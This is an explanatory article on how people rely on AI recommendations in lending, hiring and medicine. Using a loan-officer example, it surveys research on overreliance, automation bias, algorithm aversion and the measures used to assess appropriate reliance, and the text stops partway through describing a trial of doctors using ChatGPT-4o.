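# Appropriate human reliance on AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions

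## What appropriate reliance on an AI recommendation means

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means following its recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. The idea developed in research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. It now applies wherever a system recommends a decision and a person makes it, such as when a doctor receives a suggested diagnosis or a judge receives a risk score.

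Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 80 per cent. A default costs this bank about ten times what it earns on a good loan, so it lends only above a cut-off of about 91 per cent, and the model's recommendation is "decline". A loan officer, the reviewer, has the authority to accept or reject it. The officer notices three months with almost no income, telephones the applicant and learns that a burst pipe had closed the shop. The form has no field for that explanation, which is an example of soft information, meaning facts about an applicant that are hard to codify. The officer's reliance on the model is whether she then follows the recommendation or overrides it by recording a different decision. If she approves the loan, the bank may wait years to learn whether the baker repays, and if she declines it, the bank will never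 learn whether the baker would have repaid.

### Trust and reliance

The officer can rely on the model without trusting it. She may think it crude and follow it anyway because forty files are waiting. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, separates trust from reliance with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. A person's beliefs about a system produce trust, which is an attitude. Trust produces an intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance, which is an act, if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator who trusts an aid may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

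Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. So a bank that surveys its officers about their trust in the model learns little about whether they follow it in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise criticize research that has used measures of trust to assess how people use AI.

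Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. (Statisticians call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities come true at the stated rate, so that about 80 in 100 applicants given an 80 per cent chance of repaying do repay.) Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system. Suppose the bank's model is right on 97 per cent of salaried applicants and 75 per cent of people with seasonal businesses. An officer who has the same middling trust in it for both groups may be about right on average, but she will trust it too little for salaried applicants and too much for people with seasonal businesses.

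### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley classified problems in how people use automation. They defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation.

Lee and See give an example of each failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Disuse can persist despite clear evidence that an aid is accurate. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which 67 per cent of college students chose to ignore an automated aid even after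 learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever the automation doesn't do. A bank that installs a scoring model, triples each loan officer's caseload and still calls the officer the decision-maker would fit this description. The category is useful because abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, but the record of any single file shows only the officer's mistake.

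### The vocabulary of error

Research on AI mostly speaks of overreliance and underreliance, and usually defines them case by case:

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The officer overrelies if she follows the model's recommendation to decline the baker when the baker would have repaid. She underrelies if she approves the loan against that recommendation and the baker defaults. Both words describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action rather than a feeling or attitude.

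Automation bias is a narrower idea. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues). A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong prompt, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the aid gave no prompt. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, participants made both kinds of error. They acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors than participants working without it. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she declines an applicant on the model's output despite having bank statements that contradict it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip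 because the fraud check raised no flag.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and found the habit especially strong in people who had watched the algorithm perform, even when it had beaten the human. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A loan officer who has disregarded the model's scores ever since seeing it approve a loan that defaulted spectacularly shows this aversion.

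These labels are easy to mistake for explanations. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so lead organisations to adopt training or new procedures that leave some of the causes unaddressed.

Complementarity describes how well a person and a system perform together. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls them complementary if together they do better than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the final decisions only with the system's own. Neither definition requires flawless reliance. If a model is right on 90 files in 100, and an officer overrides four of its wrong recommendations and two of its right ones, the final decisions are right on 92 files, even though she followed six wrong recommendations.

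Perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images with 80 and 50 per cent accuracy on their own. Their AI assistant is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when. Both accept its answer when it is right and otherwise work alone, so both rely on it almost perfectly by the case-by-case definition. Their accuracy rises only to 82 and 55 per cent.

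### Judging by the outcome or by what the reviewer could know

Fok and Weld use two identical loan applications to show a problem with the case-by-case definition in the table above. The AI rates both applicants unlikely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. By that definition, following the AI was appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, although the loan officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, under which a reviewer relies appropriately if she follows the AI when it can be expected to outperform her and rejects its advice otherwise.

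The two standards conflict most awkwardly when the system is usually right. A reviewer who follows every recommendation of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time follows 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases, so by outcome she overrelies 50 times. If there are only two possible decisions and both kinds of error are equally bad, she can do better only by overriding recommendations that are more likely wrong than right. Before she sees any warning sign, the odds are 19 to 1 that a recommendation is right, so a sign justifies an override only if it is more than 19 times as common among the system's wrong recommendations as among its right ones.

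Few hunches are that accurate. Suppose she has noticed a sign that appears in half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones. Overriding the AI whenever she sees it corrects 25 errors but introduces 95 new ones. Her overreliance falls from 50 cases to 25, while her total errors rise from 50 to 120. Unless she has much better evidence of when the AI is wrong, her best policy is to follow every recommendation, even though that leaves 50 errors.

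Judging reliance by outcome differs even more from judging it by the information available when the two kinds of error have unequal costs. Of 100 applicants with the baker's score, 80 would repay. If the bank earns one unit on each good loan and loses ten on each default, lending to all of them earns 80 and loses 200, so the bank is right to decline them. Judged by outcome, though, 80 of those 100 recommendations are wrong, and an officer who follows them overrelies 80 times. Now suppose the officer learns from the telephone call that the gap in the baker's income has an innocent explanation, and that such applicants repay 95 per cent of the time. Lending to 100 of them earns 95 and loses 50, so the officer should override the recommendation. The override is sound even if this baker turns out to be one of the five who default.

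*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome definition has led researchers to contradictory conclusions. People who work with an AI system often do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they follow it too rarely. Yet when researchers classify the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too often. Both patterns can occur together. For example, a reviewer who accepts eight of ten wrong recommendations and rejects seven of ninety right ones is correct in 85 of 100 cases, while the system is correct in 90, yet eight of her 15 errors come from overreliance.

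Guo and colleagues address this by comparing the reviewer with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They look only at cases where the reviewer's judgement differs from the recommendation, because reliance can't be observed when the two agree. A reviewer overrelies if she sides with the system in more of those cases than the rational decision-maker would, and underrelies if she does so in fewer. She may also side with it in the wrong cases because she fails to tell good recommendations from bad, and they measure the loss from this separately from the loss due to over- or underreliance.

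Researchers have long switched between the standards. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by what a rational decision maker would do to maximise gains, but they measured both by outcomes. In their experiment, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Misuse was the error rate when the detector was wrong (0.27), and disuse was the error rate when it was right (0.13). Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments from a search that ran to December 2025 and found that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways.

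Strategy-graded reliance also has a weakness, because someone must specify what information the expectation is based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A reviewer who knows only the system's overall record can defer to it every time, but that policy cannot outperform the system. A reviewer who also looks at the case can do better, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Knowing which way a system tends to err also helps. If it very rarely gives a false positive, a reviewer can accept its positive recommendations and scrutinize only the negative ones.

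What a reviewer could know also includes available information that she didn't check. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that prompted them about events. The aided students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always accurate. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, while the unaided students missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The aided students still scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68.

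So the aid was worth having because it improved the total, but following it when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted it was still a mistake by either standard. The loan officer who never phones the baker is in a similar position, except that a call takes more effort than a glance at a gauge. How much she should check each file depends on that effort, the harm an error would do, and how likely the answer is to change her decision. Counting how often people follow wrong recommendations is useful for monitoring a process over thousands of files, but it is a poor way to judge one reviewer on one file.

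### What makes a decision high-stakes

Schoeffer and colleagues give lending, hiring and healthcare as examples of high-stakes domains. In these domains, a mistake can seriously affect a person and is hard to reverse. The baker may lose her shop before another bank considers her application, and a patient whose tumour a doctor missed cannot regain the months lost before treatment.

Reliance is also harder to judge by any standard because outcomes arrive late or never. A default on an approved loan may take years to appear. A declined applicant never gets the chance to repay, just as a rejected job candidate never gets to do the job. The bank can count the bad loans it made but can only estimate how many good ones it refused. If an officer relies too much on the AI and declines people who would have repaid, her loss record won't show those mistakes.

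Language models add cases in which no outcome could show whether a recommendation was right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models' output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people also consult them on life choices and ethical judgements, which have no clear benchmark. Even a credit memo drafted for a bank can be right about the cash flow and wrong about the lease, so an officer who signs it accepts both correct and incorrect advice.

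## Measuring whether people rely on recommendations appropriately

If a loan officer and a model both decline an applicant, the final decision doesn't show whether the officer relied on the model. She may have already decided to decline before she saw the recommendation, or she may have meant to approve the loan and changed her mind. To tell these cases apart, researchers record the recommendation and the reviewer's decisions before and after seeing it. They took the method from psychological studies of how people use other people's advice.

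### Eight patterns and two rates

Each of the three entries can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table below shows these patterns for an invented set of 1,000 loan files with two possible decisions, approve or decline. Assume for now that the bank knows the right answer for every file. At first, the officer and the model are both right on 600 files and both wrong on 100, only the officer is right on 100, and only the model is right on 200.

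| First decision | Recommendation | Final decision | Files | What the officer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 600 | Kept a right answer that the model shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Abandoned a right answer that the model shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 40 | Held firm against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Switched to wrong advice (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 150 | Switched to right advice |
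| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 50 | Held firm against right advice (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Abandoned a wrong answer that the model shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100 | Kept a wrong answer that the model shared |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use only the four patterns in which the person and the AI disagree at first, because only those show whose judgement she relied on. They also argue that it matters ethically whether someone who ends up wrong would have been right without the AI. They calculate two rates:

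- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of files with a wrong first decision and a right recommendation on which the reviewer switches. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of files with a right first decision and a wrong recommendation on which the reviewer holds firm. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent.

The officer finishes with 600 + 40 + 150 = 790 right answers, an accuracy of 79 per cent. Alone, she would have scored 70 per cent and the model 80. The ceiling is 90 per cent, because on 100 files neither of them has the right answer. The model's advice raised her accuracy by nine points, but the bank would have done one point better using the model alone. Schemmer and colleagues would therefore not call her reliance appropriate, since they require complementarity. To pass, she would have had to keep her own answer on 51 instead of 40 of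 the 100 files where only she was right, or switch on 161 instead of 150 of the 200 where only the model was right.

The sum of the two rates indicates how well an officer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who ignored the files and switched at random in 70 per cent of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of about 70 per cent and a relative self-reliance of about 30 per cent. The sum would be about 100 whatever her rate of switching. The officer in the example reaches 115, so she can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but not well.

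This check casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87 per cent and relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two rates add up to barely more than 100 per cent, because participants kept their own answer almost as often when the advice was right (about 70 per cent of the time) as when it was wrong (about 72 per cent). This looks more like a general reluctance to change answers than an ability to recognise wrong advice. These participants' accuracy was 55.50 per cent before the advice and 53.94 per cent after it.

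### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest alternative measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. In the 1,000 files it is 91 per cent, because the officer agreed with the model from the start on 700 files and switched to its answer on another 210. The same agreement rate can occur with very different levels of accuracy. Her final accuracy would have been 89 per cent if her 210 switches had included all 200 files on which only the model was right, but 71 per cent if they had included all 100 files on which only she was right.

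The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the AI's answer, here 210 out of 300, or 70 per cent. Because it leaves out the files on which she agreed with the model from the start, it is a better measure of whether the recommendation changed anything, but it still combines 150 good switches with 60 bad ones.

When the decision is a number, researchers often use *weight of advice*:

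weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the officer first puts the baker's chance of repaying at 90 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 80 per cent and settles on 85. She has moved five of the ten points towards the model, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the model's, and for a yes-or-no decision it can only show whether she switched. It also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If 90 per cent was the better estimate, moving to 85 made hers worse.

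### Comparing the reviewer with the best use of the evidence

None of these rates measures how well the officer could have done. She can't recognise every wrong recommendation if some of the model's errors can't be detected from the file. The benchmark is Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker, who, for each file, chooses between the officer's first decision and the model's recommendation.

Their calculation starts from a baseline, which is the better of always following the model and always following the officer, here 80 per cent. Suppose that a file can contain one useful sign, such as a documented explanation for a gap in income. Of the 300 files on which the officer and the model disagree, 90 have the sign, and the officer is right on 60 of them. The model is right on 170 of the other 210. A rational decision-maker would keep the officer's answer when the sign is present and follow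 the model when it is absent. That gives 600 + 60 + 170 = 830 right answers, so the benchmark is 83 per cent. With this evidence, the officer's judgement could add at most three percentage points to the model's accuracy, rather than the ten suggested by the ceiling of 90 per cent.

The rational decision-maker follows the model in 210 of the 300 disagreements, as often as the officer does, so by Guo and colleagues' definition the officer neither overrelies nor underrelies. Her four-point shortfall is all *discrimination loss*: she follows the model the right number of times, but not always on the right files. She has to learn to look for the sign, because telling her to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not fix the problem. If she had followed the model in all 300 disagreements, she would have scored 80 per cent, and the three-point shortfall would have been *reliance loss*,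 the points lost by following it too often.

Guo and colleagues found large discrimination losses when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. Participants did follow it more often than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from their judgement. The experiment was therefore unlikely to find that people and AI did better together, however well the participants behaved.

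Campagner and colleagues, whose own measures are described below, object that this framework leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level, which counts only how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it. But discrimination loss increases when a reviewer accepts wrong advice that the evidence should have led her to reject.

Estimating the benchmark is harder, because if every file is different, nobody can check how often the model was right on identical ones. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound, which assumes every outcome in the data was predictable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. For the 1,000 files, the upper bound would be the full 90 per cent. A bank that used it would blame the officer for missing things that may not have been visible.

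### Measuring influence on clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how much AI changes people's decisions. It applies a set of measures to four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final diagnosis. The paper reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples it lists add up to 314 people.

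The paper's *influence index* is the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement with the AI after the advice minus their chance-corrected agreement before it. In two of the experiments, twelve radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of their final decisions, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays agreed in 72 per cent. But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer after only 3 per cent of recommendations, against 19 per cent for the orthopaedists. The influence index was 0.00 for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The zero is doubtful, because the paper also gives values between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of the radiologists, and the X-ray result rests on 12 images. Even so, the switching rates show that the AI's influence can differ greatly between groups with similar agreement rates, which is why the index is useful.

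Two more measures compare errors with the corresponding successes. For *automation bias*, Campagner and colleagues divide the odds that a reviewer gives up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that she keeps her right answer despite wrong advice. For *self-anchoring bias*, they divide the odds that she keeps a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that she switches to the right advice. A value above 1 means the error is more common than the success. The radiologists scored 0.02 for automation bias and 6.94 for self-anchoring bias, so their main problem was ignoring good advice. The loan officer in the 1,000-file example would score about 1.5 and 0.3, which suggests that the main problem there was following bad advice.

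Campagner and colleagues also offer a single score for appropriate reliance, which is harder to defend. It gives credit for switching to right advice and for keeping a right answer despite wrong advice. If the person keeps her answer when she and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts only if her confidence rises after the advice; if both were wrong, it counts only if her confidence falls. Confidence is included because advice can affect someone without changing her decision. But with the same decisions, the loan officer could score anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89, depending on how her confidence changed on the 700 files where she agreed with the model. An expert who was already certain of a correct diagnosis would get no credit for keeping it when the AI agreed.

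Published scores for the same experiment can also differ. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) uses the same formula as *Under what influence* and some of the same experiments. In one, 21 clinicians read 20 electrocardiograms. That experiment scores 0.52 in *Under what influence* and 0.17 in *Calibrating Reliance*. Because *Calibrating Reliance* proposes corrective measures for any score below 0.20, a hospital could reach opposite conclusions about whether these clinicians need them, depending on which paper's score it used.

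The 1,000-file example assumes that the officer never changes an answer she shares with the model. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found no such changes in a preliminary test with ten students. In the clinical data, however, the radiologists changed their diagnosis after 6 per cent of recommendations but moved to the AI's answer after only 3 per cent. If they had only two answers to choose from, all the other changes were away from an answer they had shared with the AI, and Schemmer and colleagues' two rates exclude such cases.

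### No standard measure

Raees and Papangelis found three competing approaches in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which leaves out a reviewer's first decision and counts her as overreliant whenever she ends up with the AI's wrong answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and the other two used a "dominance" view, which labels each of the eight patterns as beneficial or detrimental.

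The choice greatly affects the results. In the 1,000 files, the model is wrong on 200, and the officer ends up with its wrong answer on 160 of them. Her overreliance is 80 per cent by the traditional count. It is 60 per cent by Schemmer and colleagues' count, which includes only the 100 of those files on which she was right at first. Her underreliance is about 6 per cent of the model's 800 right recommendations by the traditional count, but 25 per cent by theirs. Someone comparing two experiments that used different counts could easily conclude that people had behaved differently when only the calculation differed.

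Terms for the same behavior also differ. When a reviewer abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", but in the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis recommend standard measures but warn that existing ones may not apply to professional work, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or other novices.

### Using the measures outside experiments

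Most of these measures require a person's initial decision, which few workplaces record. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's advice. For example, a loan officer may open a file that already shows the model's score.

When a reviewer records no decision before seeing the recommendation, her reliance can be classified only by whether she followed or overrode it and whether she was right to. In the 1,000 files, the officer rightly followed the model on 750 and wrongly followed it on 160. Of her 90 overrides, 40 were right and 50 were wrong. The bank can learn from this that her overrides did slightly more harm than good. But it can't learn that she would have been right only 70 per cent of the time alone, or that she gave up 60 right answers after seeing the recommendation.

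Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against judging reliance by accuracy alone. If the bank ordered the officer to follow every recommendation, her accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 per cent, but she would no longer be reviewing anything.

The bank could ask her to record a first decision, but this may change the behaviour it wants to measure, because she may be reluctant to give up an answer she has committed to. In the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians kept their first diagnosis in 72 per cent of the cases in which the AI contradicted it. All of them had recorded that diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the figure may overstate how often they would reject AI advice they saw from the start.

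The direct evidence on whether people use an AI's advice better after making their own prediction is disputed. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's immediately. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, so similar accuracy did not necessarily mean both groups had used the advice equally well.

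Even when an officer's first decision is recorded, useful cases accumulate slowly. Relative self-reliance is based on only 100 of the 1,000 files. For an officer who reviewed 100 files in the same proportions, it would be based on ten. If she held firm on four of them, her rate would again be 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. Campagner and colleagues prefer their bias measures partly because these use every case, but the extra cases contain almost no information about what the officer does when she and the model disagree.

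Experimenters can get around a shortage of wrong advice by including more of it. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People may behave differently with a system that errs so often, so rates measured this way may not apply to everyday work. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly capable AI and too little on less capable AI.

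All measures of appropriateness also need a known right answer. Schemmer and colleagues knew which reviews in their study were fake because crowd workers had written them for an earlier research project. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it declines would have repaid their loans. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have mostly developed these measures on classification tasks with fixed answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of decisions with several defensible answers, instead measures how much people's decisions change after they receive AI advice, which can't show whether those changes were appropriate.

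## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones

A bank can measure how often its loan officers follow wrong recommendations without learning why. An officer may skip the bank statements because the model is usually right, or read them with the model's answer in mind. She may have forty files waiting, or assume that a colleague will catch any mistake. She may reject a sound recommendation because she remembers the last loan the model got badly wrong. These causes call for different remedies, and giving her more time will do little if she doesn't think the statements are worth opening.

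### Less checking when an aid is usually right

The first experiments on automation bias used flying tasks. In Skitka's flight-simulator study, students with an automated aid missed many of the events it didn't alert them to. Students without the aid caught almost all of them, so the task wasn't too hard. The aided students had probably stopped watching their gauges closely because they expected an alert.

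Radiologists also look less closely when an AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly cleared some images that showed cancer. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time.

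Checking less can be a sensible response to a good system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to find the right one herself. She checks only if the risk of a mistake outweighs the effort. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad for her as the effort of checking a file. If the AI is right on 85 per cent of files, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If it is right on 95 per cent, she accepts every answer and gets 5 per cent wrong.

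The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although the reviewer is better off because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra mistakes. Her employer may disagree if it suffers most of the harm from those mistakes. The example depends on her checks always finding the right answer. If they found it only 90 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent AI would produce better decisions even if nobody checked it.

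Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and he asked the recruiters to judge that ability alone, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate it was.

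Recruiters followed the AI that was 85 per cent accurate about 74 per cent of the time, and the one that was 75 per cent accurate about 53 per cent of the time. Those with the less accurate AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the more accurate AI or no AI spent about 20. So the less accurate AI made recruiters work longer, but there is little sign that the more accurate one made them work less than they would have alone.

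The effect on accuracy is less certain. Recruiters made the right decision about 72 per cent of the time without AI, 74 per cent with the better AI and 75 per cent with the weaker one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The group with the weaker AI scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but the evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

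Recruiters with the better AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had always followed it. They fell about ten points short because, for every 100 applications, they rejected about ten more right recommendations than wrong ones. "Falling asleep" is a poor description of this because, although these recruiters may have checked less than they should have, they also overrode the AI too often.

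### Anchoring on the first answer

A reviewer who looks at the evidence may still interpret it to fit an answer she has already seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

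| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused. The researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so the drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The drop also doesn't separate reduced checking, where a radiologist barely looks at the image, from anchoring, where she studies it carefully but sees what the suggestion led her to expect.

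Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would abandon an AI's answer once the evidence contradicted it. They asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. But the labels did not predict who would recover, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

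Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The doctors rated it at 67.6 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

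It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels at first, when they had nothing else to go on, but they were wrong to keep believing them after seeing dozens of outcomes. The labels also limited the evidence the doctors saw, because a doctor who rarely gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients rarely saw it work for them. The problem is worse for a loan officer, who never sees whether the applicants she declined would have repaid, so her experience can't correct a model that underrates them.

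Knowing that advice comes from an AI may itself make people defer to it. In an experiment with real payoffs, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that this knowledge alone led people to follow advice that contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. Following the advice often cost them money and hurt third parties.

If anchoring causes overreliance, showing the recommendation later should reduce it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it only selectively can reduce overreliance, but people then disregarded correct advice more often.

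### Rare errors, competing tasks and shared responsibility

The more accurate a system is, the less practice its reviewers get at catching its mistakes. If the bank's model is wrong on one file in 100 and an officer reviews 20 files a day, she sees a wrong recommendation about once a week. It looks like all the others, and most of the time she checks a file carefully, she finds no mistake.

Few experiments with professionals come close to these conditions, because researchers need enough errors to analyse. The AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and the imperfect AIs given to recruiters were wrong on 15 or 25 per cent of applications. Such frequent errors could make people more suspicious than they would be at work, but they also give people more chances to go wrong, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate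 the problem.

Competing tasks make monitoring harder. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people watch an automated system for failures while steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. They missed more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who only had to monitor the system caught failures well. A loan officer who answers the phone and chases missing documents while reviewing scores is more like the people who had several tasks.

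Time pressure can have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more attention than they have. For the officer, this can be a reasonable way to ration her time, especially if the bank counts the files she completes but not the errors she catches. Fatigue late in a shift may add to the problem.

Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily prevent these errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Each person may have left the checking to the other, but the result would look the same if both simply trusted the aid.

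People seem to check more when they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer automation bias errors among people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. An AI system makes accountability easier to blur, because an officer can say that she followed the model while its developers can say that an officer reviewed every decision.

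### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to spot than a wrong score given without reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident text with citations leads people to mistake polish for reliability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. But randomised trials have measured what happens when doctors receive wrong advice from these models.

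*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

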